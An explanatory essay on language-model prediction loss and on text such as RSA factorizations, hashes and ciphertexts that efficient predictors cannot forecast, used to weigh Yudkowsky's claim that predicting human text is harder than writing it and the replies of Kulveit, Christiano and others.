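# Hashes, Ciphertexts and Factorizations: Text That No Efficient Predictor Can Forecast

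## Prediction loss, ideal predictors and functions that are hard to reverse

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning probabilities to what comes next in a text, given what came before. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly on this task. Most text is only partly predictable. After "she opened the" several words could follow, and no amount of calculation will settle which one the writer chose. Other text is hard to predict even though the earlier text fully determines it. If a web page prints a large number and then its prime factors, only one set of factors is possible, but nobody has published a fast method of finding them. Hashes and encrypted messages, both products of cryptography, can be hard to predict for the same reason. Such text has become a stock example in debates about how hard prediction is, including the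 argument that predicting human text is harder than writing it. These debates concern the difference between what the earlier text determines and what a computer can work out from it in a reasonable time.

### Loss, entropy and excess loss

Language models predict tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The model's loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually appears there. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A probability of 1/2 then gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of 10 bits, since 1024 is 2¹⁰. If the model gave the token a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

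Losses add up along a text. Suppose a model gave three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024. It then gave the whole string the product of these, 1/8192, and its total loss is 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write the loss of a model M on a text t as

L(M, t) = −Σ log₂ M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the positions in the text and each term is the loss on one token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make the average of this quantity small. The bits are bits in the ordinary sense, too. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program, and the compressed text takes up at most 2 bits more than the predictor's total loss on it. The 13-bit string above would fit into 15.

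No predictor can bring the average loss to zero on a source that is really uncertain. Take a source that prints A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time, each letter independent of the last. A predictor with exactly these probabilities loses 1 bit on every A and 2 bits on every B or C, an average of 1.5 bits per letter, and no other choice of probabilities does better. This minimum is the entropy of the source. If D(x) is the probability that a source D produces the text x, the entropy is

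H(D) = −Σ D(x) log₂ D(x)

Now take a predictor that has the letters mixed up and gives A and B a quarter each and C a half. Its loss is 2 bits on A, 2 on B and 1 on C, which averages to 1.75 bits at the rates at which the letters really come. The average loss of one distribution on text from another goes by the name of cross-entropy. The surplus here, 0.25 bits, is the predictor's excess loss (textbooks call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the relation holds in general:

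cross-entropy = entropy + excess loss

Excess loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match those of the source. The entropy term is a property of the text, so no training can lower it. In practice, a developer measures only the sum of the two terms. Because nobody knows the true distribution of human writing, the developer cannot tell from the measured loss how much of it a better predictor could remove.

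### The ideal predictor has unlimited time

The formula for entropy includes only probabilities, not computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computational capacity. The ideal loss on a text, which equals its entropy, is therefore the average loss of a predictor that has the true distribution and unlimited computing time.

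The assumption matters a great deal when the next token follows from the context by a long calculation, though it seems harmless for ordinary prose. If the context allows only one continuation, that continuation has probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the ideal loss is zero, however long the calculation takes.

A real predictor has to finish in a reasonable time, so theorists usually call a predictor efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the text's length n, such as n² or n³. At a length of 400, n³ is 64 million, which is trivial for a modern computer, while 2ⁿ has 121 digits. The achievable loss on a text is the lowest average loss that any efficient predictor can reach, and it is never below the ideal loss. If the text has zero entropy given its context, any achievable loss above zero is due only to the limit on computing time, but whether such a gap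 exists has to be proved.

### Products and their prime factors

Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 on paper and get 8051. Going back takes longer. To find the factors of 8051 by trial, one divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and the first that divides evenly is 83, the twenty-third prime. The imbalance gets worse with size. A computer multiplies two primes of several hundred digits in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method for an ordinary computer recovers them from the product in polynomial time. (A method for quantum computers exists, but it needs a far larger machine than anyone has built.)

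The best-known examples of such products are the RSA numbers. According to Scientific American, RSA Security published a list of them in 1991, each the product of secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, and that the challenge numbers help gauge how secure it is. *RSA-896*, which Weis (2026) posted on September 19, 2026, is a good example of the text at issue. It lists the 270 digits of the product, followed by its two prime factors of 135 digits each.

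Suppose a predictor reads this page from the top. After the product, it has to predict the smaller prime, which begins 636606729. The product determines those digits, given that the smaller factor comes first, so the ideal loss on them is zero. However, an efficient predictor has no known way to find them unless the factorization was in its training data. Once the smaller prime is on the page, a single division gives the larger one, so a competent predictor should have almost no loss on the remaining 135 digits. If the page had printed the primes first, the product would have been easy to predict by multiplying them.

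The difficulty of factoring depends heavily on the size of the number. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a factoring program for graphics cards, factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in under two minutes on a consumer card. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 250-digit RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, spread over tens of thousands of machines. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis factored RSA-896 (896 bits, not digits) in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years and existing software adapted by the AI model Claude. Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the size now in common use, would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit number factored sixteen days before RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers such keys beyond the reach of non-quantum computers.

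### Hashes and their plaintexts

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public function computes from a text, called the plaintext. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271. Changing one letter scrambles the whole output, and the two strings show no visible relation to each other or to the word.

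A computer can compute a hash in around a millionth of a second. To recover the plaintext from a hash, cryptographers have published no method much better than hashing candidates until one matches. So when a web page shows a hash and then the text it was computed from, the hash may determine the text completely and still be useless to an efficient predictor. A hash can determine the text only if the text is fairly short. A 256-bit hash can single out a password or a title, but a great many possible books share any given hash.

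Difficulty also depends on how guessable the plaintext is. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, who had advance knowledge of an unpublished Anthropic paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title in November 2026. The hash would let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it in the meantime. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". The models supplied candidates, and the right one could be confirmed by hashing it, which is easy, so nobody had to reverse the function. For a random password of twenty characters, the same approach would have more than 10³⁹ equally plausible candidates to try.

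### Ciphertexts without their keys

Encryption turns a plaintext into a ciphertext using a key, a string of random bits that the sender and recipient keep secret. Encryption and decryption are both quick with the key, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method can recover the plaintext without it, provided that the encryption system is sound.

Eisele describes an application that sends a confidential design to a manufacturing partner every Friday. It encrypts the design with a standard system called AES under a fresh 256-bit key, encrypts that key with the partner's public RSA key, and sends both ciphertexts together. The partner uses its private RSA key to recover the AES key, then uses the AES key to decrypt the design. Suppose the encrypted file ended up on a web page with the readable design printed underneath. A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible AES keys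 and keep the one that yields a sensible design. In practice only one will, because the design is much longer than the key and a wrong key produces gibberish. The ciphertext therefore determines the plaintext, even though the key appears nowhere on the page.

When the key is short and the message is long, the ciphertext contains all the information needed to recover the message, and the only obstacle is computation. If the sender instead uses a random key as long as the message, and uses it only once, every message of that length remains possible, and even the ideal predictor gets no information from the ciphertext beyond the message's length.

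### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Multiplication of primes and hashing are candidates for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of inputs. In the definition that Mazor and colleagues use, an algorithm receives only the output computed from a random n-bit input. It succeeds if it finds any input that gives the same output, not necessarily the original one. The function is one-way if every efficient algorithm's probability of success shrinks, as n grows, faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. The function must therefore be hard to invert on typical inputs, not just on a few.

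The definition concerns what happens as the problem size grows, so strictly it does not apply to SHA-256, whose output has a fixed length, or to any single RSA number. For these, practitioners estimate how many operations the best known attack would need.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. One way to build such a generator is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Finzi and colleagues note that the machine-learning library JAX produces its random numbers this way. They also cite Andrew Yao's 1982 result that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient predictor, given the earlier bits of its output, can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits,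 the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, but an efficient predictor's total loss on it is close to a million bits.

If one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom generators, because there is a general way to build a generator from any one-way function. Cryptographers widely believe that both exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle P versus NP, one of the most famous open questions in computer science. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes this as the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes seconds to check but much longer to solve. Anyone can check a proposed input to a one-way function by running the function forwards, so if everything easy to check were also easy to find (P = NP), every such function would be easy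 to invert. One-way functions therefore require P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist, because the hard cases could be too rare to be useful.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the probability at 96%. His estimate had been 97%. It fell to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about hardness, and rose to 96% when the two companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

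Even if one-way functions exist, a particular function believed to be one-way may not be. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, but they wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". If any of these weaknesses makes it possible to efficiently reverse a function that people thought was one-way, then the achievable loss on the corresponding text was always low, and people had overestimated it.

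## The case that predicting text is harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a language model trained on human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He rejected the argument that training only makes a model sound like human authors, and so gives it no reason to pick up an ability that none of them had. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the post on April 8, 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and then asks whether the difficulty of this task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

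*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter article, argues against the common belief in a human ceiling, a matter its writer admits to having been confused about for a long time. Like Yudkowsky, the article answers that predicting a text is sometimes much harder than producing it.

### Products printed before their factors

Yudkowsky starts with a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet, in which each entry gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The person who made it might have chosen 83 and 97, multiplied them, and typed 8051 at the start of the line. That person only had to multiply, but a predictor reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict 83.

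If the primes have 135 digits each, a predictor that cannot factor, and so gives every digit a probability of 1/10, has a loss of about 448 bits on the first prime. A predictor that could factor would have almost no loss there. The ability to factor would therefore improve prediction of this text, although writing it did not require that ability. Yudkowsky concludes from this that no law limits the intelligence needed to predict a text to that of the person or process that produced it.

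One such list is enough to refute a general rule. Even if someone found a fast factoring method, an author could write the list without knowing the method, but a predictor would need it.

Weis's page with the factors of RSA-896 is a slightly different case, because Weis had to find the factors before he could print them. But he had ten days and many graphics cards, which a predictor lacks. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about ordinary writing. People spend hours or days on much of the text on the internet, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in a limited number of steps, one for each layer of its network (he guesses around 200). A predictor may need more skill than the author because it has less time.

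Yudkowsky does not expect models to succeed at the factoring task, writing that "GPT obviously isn't going to predict that successfully for significantly-sized primes". His example is about how much ability the task could reward, not how much of it a model will acquire.

### A realistic pair and a particular pair

Hashes produce the same asymmetry. Anyone can hash a phrase and print the hash before the phrase, but a predictor has to recover the phrase from the hash. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the task of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that researchers have used mostly to produce images. In a GAN, a generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real examples. Training makes the discriminator better at spotting fakes and the generator better at producing fakes that the discriminator mistakes for real examples.

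Suppose the real examples are lines that each contain a hash and then its plaintext, and the discriminator has learned to compute the hash function. A generator that prints 64 random characters and then a phrase will fail, because the discriminator can hash the phrase and compare. The generator can easily pass, without reversing a hash, by choosing a phrase first, hashing it, and printing the hash followed by the phrase. If it chooses each phrase as often as real authors do, its lines have exactly the same distribution as real ones, and no discriminator can do better than chance.

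The predictor has a harder task because someone else has already chosen the phrase. A GAN's generator can print any of the countless valid pairs, but the predictor has to put its probability on the one that is on the page. Yudkowsky argues more generally that predicting a particular X takes more intelligence than generating a realistic X, and that GPTs therefore have a much harder training task than GANs.

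There is good reason to think that ideal prediction is at least as hard as writing, because anyone with a perfect predictor can write perfectly by drawing each token at random according to the predicted probabilities. Nobody knows an equally efficient way to turn a writer into a predictor. But prediction is not always harder. If a source prints letters at random, a program with the frequency of each letter can do both tasks equally well. Prediction becomes harder when the earlier text contains information about the next token that takes a lot of work to extract.

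### Printing a hash before its text

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the same example to show that drawing tokens from an imperfect predictor can go badly wrong. Suppose a model has trained on many lines that give a hash and then its plaintext, and must now write a new one. It could choose a phrase, compute its hash, and print the hash followed by the phrase. This is easy and would produce flawless lines, but the commenter argued that training on prediction will steer a model away from it. On this argument, a GPT will instead print a random-looking hash that it didn't compute from any phrase, followed by an unrelated phrase.

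Training scores the probabilities that a model gives to lines other people wrote, not the lines it writes itself. If a model internally chooses its own phrase, the hash it predicts will almost certainly be wrong, because that phrase is unrelated to the one the real author hashed.

SHA-256 hashes usually appear in hexadecimal, which has 16 symbols, each about equally common. A model that gives each symbol a probability of 1/16 loses 4 bits on every character. Suppose the model instead hashes a phrase of its own, gives the first character of that hash a probability of 0.9, and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 15 symbols. One time in sixteen it is right and loses only 0.15 bits. The rest of the time it loses 7.2 bits. Its average loss is about 6.8 bits, compared with 4 bits if it had treated the character as random.

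The commenter also considered a cleverer program that holds a set of phrases and discards those whose hashes disagree with the characters printed so far. When this program writes a line itself, it can choose each character from the hashes still in the set, so it always ends with a phrase that fits. In training, the characters come from somebody else's hash. A set of a million phrases will be down to about one after five characters, since 16⁵ is roughly a million, and usually empty soon after. An empty set can't help predict the remaining characters, so a program that relied on it would predict real lines badly even though it could write perfect ones.

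A second commenter asked why the model could not predict the phrase too. The first replied that the task is hard by construction, and that a model able to break SHA-256 would confirm Yudkowsky's point anyway, because the people who wrote the lines could not break it. The argument requires plaintexts with enough entropy, because a model that can guess the phrase in advance can also guess the hash.

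How much guessing helps is easy to work out. Suppose the author picks one of N equally likely phrases, and a predictor has time to hash K of them. The predictor can give each pair it has worked out its true probability, 1/N, and treat all other hashes as random. If the author's phrase is among the K, the predictor saves the 256 bits it would otherwise have lost on the hash. If not, it does no worse than before. Its average saving per line is

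256 × K/N bits

If the predictor writes a line itself, K/N is also the probability that the hash matches the phrase. With a million possible phrases and time to hash them all, the saving is the full 256 bits and every line is correct. (Guessing the title of Anthropic's unpublished paper from its hash similarly worked because there were few enough plausible titles to check.) With 10¹⁸ phrases and time to hash only a million, the saving is less than a billionth of a bit and one line in a trillion is correct.

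The two commenters disagreed about cases like the last one. The second argued that raising the probability of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ is still a benefit, at least in principle. The first answered that training removes a strategy that succeeds so rarely, because giving each character its base rate works better. They may have had different models in mind. A model that gave the true hash a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ on every line would lose only 33 bits on it instead of 256, but it would need to cover about ten billion candidate phrases. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a single phrase, and is right on one line in ten billion, does far worse than one that treats the hash as random. The second commenter eventually accepted a narrower conclusion, that models which predict from left to right are at a disadvantage when the forward step is hard and the reverse step is easy.

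An efficient predictor can therefore be worse at writing these lines than a GAN's generator or a person with a hashing program. It is trained to predict the lines, which is harder than writing them, and failing at prediction leaves it unable to write them. A model that can make notes or run a program before it answers can avoid this problem by choosing the phrase first.

### Errors, experiments and invented words

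Most of Yudkowsky's examples involve more ordinary text than lists of hashes. One example is text that contains human errors. Suppose a web page shows the long multiplications of a pupil who often forgets to carry. For 83 × 97, the pupil adds 581 and 7470, forgets a carry, and writes 7951. A good predictor has to notice the habit from earlier problems, do the multiplication, and work out where the slip will occur, while the pupil only has to make it. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a character so well that she makes the character's mistakes, without being equally prone to them herself.

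He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events nobody could have foreseen. He cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes "of which the text is a shadow". To predict the result of a chemistry experiment, a model would have to know something about the chemicals, not just how chemists write.

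Yudkowsky's last example is a person who makes up nonsense words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that has read everything this person posted, hears the first three words, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, losing only 2.3 bits on a word that hardly anyone else would have considered. Such a mind could play the person convincingly, but it would have to be far more intelligent than the person.

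These examples are closer to real text than the factoring example, but they prove less. The ideal loss on the factors is zero, but nobody knows the ideal loss on "mongo". The speaker's choice of that word may depend on small accidents in the brain that left no trace in any earlier text, in which case even a predictor with unlimited time would do badly. The same is true of some of the news. The pupil's sums are partly predictable, because a predictor can anticipate the pupil's habits but not random slips.

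### What Yudkowsky says he is claiming

Yudkowsky goes much further near the end of the post, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPT task is harder than being an actual human. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that human brains also work on a prediction task with no upper limit, predicting what the senses will report. Yudkowsky replied that he had not compared the GPT task with every task one could ascribe to a brain. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPT task. He wrote the post to rebut people who say that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than that text. He agreed that the GPT task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if one imagines perfect performance at those too.

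Direct evidence for this modest version comes from the 2022 paper *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, which compared people with several models. The people did consistently worse than even Fairseq-125M, a small model about the size and quality of GPT-1, both at picking the right token and on perplexity, a measure that rises with the average loss. Being human is therefore not enough to predict even ordinary text, without hashes, as well as a small model does. But a model of that quality writes far worse than the people it beat, so a better-than-human score at prediction can go along with very limited abilities elsewhere.

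Some later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* were not satisfied. One accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The reviewer thought the post shows that the training task is prediction, but that its title and last line describe the trained models themselves. The reviewer also questioned Yudkowsky's inference that GPTs probably do not think as humans do, because their task is both different from being human and harder. The reviewer pointed out that this inference depends mostly on whether the task is different.

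Another reviewer defended the post as a claim about incentives. On this reading, a model with roughly human ability can still lower its loss by becoming more able, so training still rewards improvement. A further comment adds that the same is true of almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and someone (apparently Yudkowsky) confirmed this as "my intended reading". This makes the claim easy to accept but less striking, because nobody expects chess programs to stop at human level. The post adds that this is still true when humans wrote the training text.

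The examples do not show that any model will surpass the people who wrote its training text by learning to predict them. Training changes a network in small steps and keeps the changes that lower the loss. With the pupil's sums, a slightly better grasp of the pupil's habits gives a slightly lower loss, so training can improve the network gradually. But with large products, a network that has learned only part of a factoring method still cannot predict the digits, and its loss stays near 448 bits until the whole method works.

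Models that surpass the people who wrote their training text would not settle the question either, unless they had learned from prediction alone. The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge wrote in 2024 that the question was already losing practical importance, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback.

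## The case that impossible predictions say little about what a model learns

Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, but objected to his reasoning. In a comment posted the day after *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is very weak evidence of what a learner will get from working on it.

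### Lottery numbers

Kulveit argues that we can't learn much about people who try to predict winning lottery numbers from the difficulty of the task. They have every incentive to succeed, but the task is impossible for them. One can imagine a mind that would succeed, but he thinks this soon means imagining gods and abandoning physics altogether.

A lottery can closely resemble a hash. If it draws six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible results, and a player who treats them all as equally likely has a loss of 23.7 bits per draw. If the operator picks the numbers with a pseudorandom generator and a 256-bit seed, eleven published draws contain about 261 bits, which is roughly enough to identify the seed. The ideal loss on later draws would then be close to zero, but the players' loss would stay at 23.7 bits despite their incentive to reduce it.

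Kulveit thinks everyone faces tasks like this, because brains learn partly by predicting sensory input. He mentions a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. The friend's brain needed a predictive model of what a very large number of particle collisions would look like after detectors and computers had processed them. Predicting sensory input perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone could understand. Humans fall far short of that, and the difficulty of perfect prediction does not indicate where their abilities stop.

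### Limited resources

Kulveit explains the difference between task and ability by what he calls cognitive economy. People and GPTs both have to divide limited computing resources among many predictions. If a list of numbers is labeled as random, a sensible predictor will give each digit its base rate and use its resources elsewhere, especially if working backwards to the process that made the numbers would take a lot of computation.

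The value of a skill in training also depends on how often it helps. If a network had room for one more skill, learning to factor large numbers might save 448 bits once in every ten billion tokens, while learning a common point of grammar might save a tenth of a bit once in every thousand. The grammar would save over two thousand times as many bits per token on average, even before counting how much of the network each skill would take up. Another commenter noted that training gives every token equal weight. After "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether a model knows the country, but the model's loss on "capital" counts as much as its loss on "Kenya".

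Cognitive economy also weakens Yudkowsky's example of human error. He compared a good predictor to an actress who can play a character's mistakes without being prone to them. Kulveit answers that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that produces it. To predict the answers of a pupil who multiplies without carrying, a network can multiply the same way. It needs to recognise the habit but not to be better at arithmetic than the pupil. Kulveit puts a mind that could predict random errors in the same class as one that could predict the lottery.

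### Harder than being human

Yudkowsky had also called the GPT task harder than being an actual human. Kulveit replied that this looked like a type error, a programmer's term for combining incompatible kinds of things, such as adding a number to a name. Anyone can do a prediction task well or badly, so its difficulty depends on the score required. Comparing it with being human requires specifying how well each must be done.

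Which task is harder then depends on the performance threshold set for each. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting the signals in one's own retina well enough to live an ordinary life. Kulveit accepted this but found it uninformative. He preferred to compare the human task at human level with the GPT task at GPT-4's level, and saw no way to rank them because each would fail at the other's task. His phone can store a random 50,000-digit number far more easily than he can memorize one, but that is little evidence of which is more capable.

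Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, made similar comparisons on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Yudkowsky posted there. He thought nearly perfect evolutionary fitness is probably harder to achieve than nearly perfect text prediction. Comparing the performance that GPT-4 and humans have actually reached, he thought it is probably much easier to match GPT-4's loss than to match people at what they do.

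In the later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a defender of the post took "being an actual human" to mean having a human level of ability. On this reading, training rewards some predictions that no one with only human ability could make. Yudkowsky had told Kulveit much the same, and his sentence is true if read this way. Kulveit's objection therefore corrects Yudkowsky's wording but does not refute the narrower claim.

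Even a superhuman score at prediction may simply reflect breadth. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, which no single person could do. He compared it to Amazon's recommendation software, which serves a hundred million customers better than any one person could, although someone who studied a single customer closely would probably serve that customer better. He thought humanity as a whole would beat GPT-4 at prediction if each person studied one other person's writings in depth. Breadth could partly explain why small models predict ordinary text better than people do.

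### Rock paper scissors with encrypted moves

Christiano agreed that perfect text prediction is much harder than being human, and that training towards it could produce wildly superhuman systems. But he wrote that because models were nowhere near perfect, the difficulty of the task was not a very meaningful quantity. When someone asked why not, he described a game of rock paper scissors in which one player sees the other's move in advance, encrypted with RSA.

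A player who could break the encryption would win every round. (The encryption has to include random padding, or a player could encrypt all three moves with the public key and see which result matched.) Everyone else can do no better than choosing at random, which wins a third of the time. In one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because perfect play requires breaking RSA. But Christiano argued that if a trained program wins 33% of its rounds, the difficulty of perfect play is not an interesting fact about that program.

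A commenter on another copy of Yudkowsky's post took this thought further. The commenter argued that explanations of RSA keys with worked examples must exist somewhere online, so a perfect predictor would have to complete a sentence that gives a very large number and then lists its prime factors. The commenter saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network, at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of training text, would come close to this. The commenter concluded that perfect prediction was irrelevant, and that anyone who wanted others to worry about very good prediction first had to show that it was plausible.

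Yudkowsky had already conceded this about large products. He only wanted to refute the belief in a human ceiling, which does not require a model that succeeds, and the example seems to work for that purpose. BabyBeluga, a commenter on the EA Forum, described conversations with skilled Google engineers who believed that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is only as intelligent as the people who wrote it. They changed their minds when they heard about hashes and plaintexts. The RSA commenter is right that perfect prediction is out of reach, but this does not support the belief in a human ceiling. It does mean that evidence for how good models will become has to come from elsewhere.

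### The minimum and the slope

The best reply to Kulveit came from the defender who had read "being an actual human" as a level of ability. This reviewer granted that the minimum of a loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach, and that the system's limits and design matter more. But the reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky's argument was about the slope of the loss at roughly human ability.

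On a graph with ability along the bottom and loss up the side, the minimum is the lowest point on the curve, and for a line with a hash and its plaintext it may lie impossibly far to the right. Training depends on the slope, which is how steeply the curve falls at the model's current ability. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation does not depend on how low the loss could eventually go.

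In these terms, people who believe in a human ceiling think the curve flattens at human ability. Yudkowsky's examples are meant to show that it is still falling there. Lottery players gain nothing from small improvements in skill, so the lottery comparison fails if better guesses about text lower the loss. The argument then depends on how far the curve falls for partial skill, which varies greatly among Yudkowsky's examples.

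### Partial skill on hashes, factors and case notes

Some lines might each give a hash and then the password behind it, drawn at random from 2⁶⁰ equally likely strings. As with guessed phrases, a predictor's average saving grows in proportion to the number of candidates it has time to hash. With a million candidates, it saves about 0.00000000005 bits of the 60 it would otherwise lose on the password. A predictor a thousand times faster would still save less than a ten-millionth of a bit. To save half of the 60 bits, a predictor would have to test about 6 × 10¹⁷ candidates. The loss curve is almost flat over the whole range in which people and present networks could lie, and falls only far beyond it. The reviewer's reply therefore fails for hashes of unguessable text. The reply does better if the plaintexts are common words or popular passwords, but then a network can lower its loss by memorising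 their hashes, which takes no skill at reversing the function.

Factoring is less clear-cut. The prime factors of a large product end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a network that has learned this saves 1.3 of the 448 bits on a 135-digit prime. It can gain little more until it can do the whole factorization. But a real list might also contain small products such as 8051. A network that learned to factor four-digit products, then five-digit ones, would lower its loss at every stage until the products became too large to factor in the number of steps it can perform. Training experiments would have to show whether networks make even this much progress.

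Ordinary text about the world is different. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they do not understand. They record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever, and a model has to predict the fever from the text before it. As with a hash, writing the text is easier than predicting it, because the doctors only have to record what happens.

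Suppose that fever follows in 80% of these cases, but a model that has learned only how often coughs and fevers occur together in general gives it a probability of 30%. The model's average loss on whether fever follows is 1.49 bits. A model that has partly learned the pattern and assigns 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and one that assigns 80% has a loss of 0.72 bits. Partly learning the pattern therefore achieves more than half of the possible reduction in loss. No predictor may be able to remove the last 0.72 bits, if nothing in the notes determines which patients avoid the fever, but learning more of the pattern still lowers the loss. Similarly, nobody could deduce every property of a newly discovered bacterium from earlier papers, but a reader who can work out some of them will have a lower loss than one who can work out none.

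Measurements on real models also suggest that the curve does not flatten at human level. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports that even small models predict ordinary text better than people do, so if the incentive to improve ended at human level, it would have ended years ago. An earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, says that people with a few more hours of practice could plausibly beat the smaller models of 2017, though not modern ones.

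Losses have kept falling since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the text was fixed, its entropy did not change, so the entire fall was in excess loss.

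These figures are good evidence against a curve that flattens at human level, but they do not show which abilities produced the fall. Larger networks, more data and better training methods all contribute to such a trend. The figures also do not show any progress on hashes, since a predictor can become much better at code while still giving each character of a hash a probability of 1/16.

### Two routes to a good prediction

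Even where better prediction does require more ability, Christiano thought the loss left open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting what a person would say. One could test this by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them.

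Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, so its direct guess may draw on more than any person could explain. He agreed that, in the limit of very good prediction, a model would have to be intelligent to predict people and would gain almost nothing from copying them. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, and thought only experience would show which method mattered more until then.

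A discussion of chess under the same post shows how the two routes can lead to different results. A commenter, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game and no games played by computers. It would use its resources to model what someone like Magnus Carlsen would play on a good day, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that this limit applies only if text follows the order of events. He argued that if each record lists the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level when given a heading that lists White as the winner.

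Shlomi probably claimed too much for the heading. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose that in some position people play a certain strong move 10% of the time, and that White wins 60% of the games with that move but only 50% of all games from the position. A heading that records a win for White then raises the probability of the move only from 10% to 12%. An accurate predictor would play like people in games they won, which is better than they usually play but not superhuman. But to predict 12% rather than 10%, it has to judge how much the move helps White. Training on such records therefore rewards a model for judging chess well, even though its own moves may hardly show that skill.

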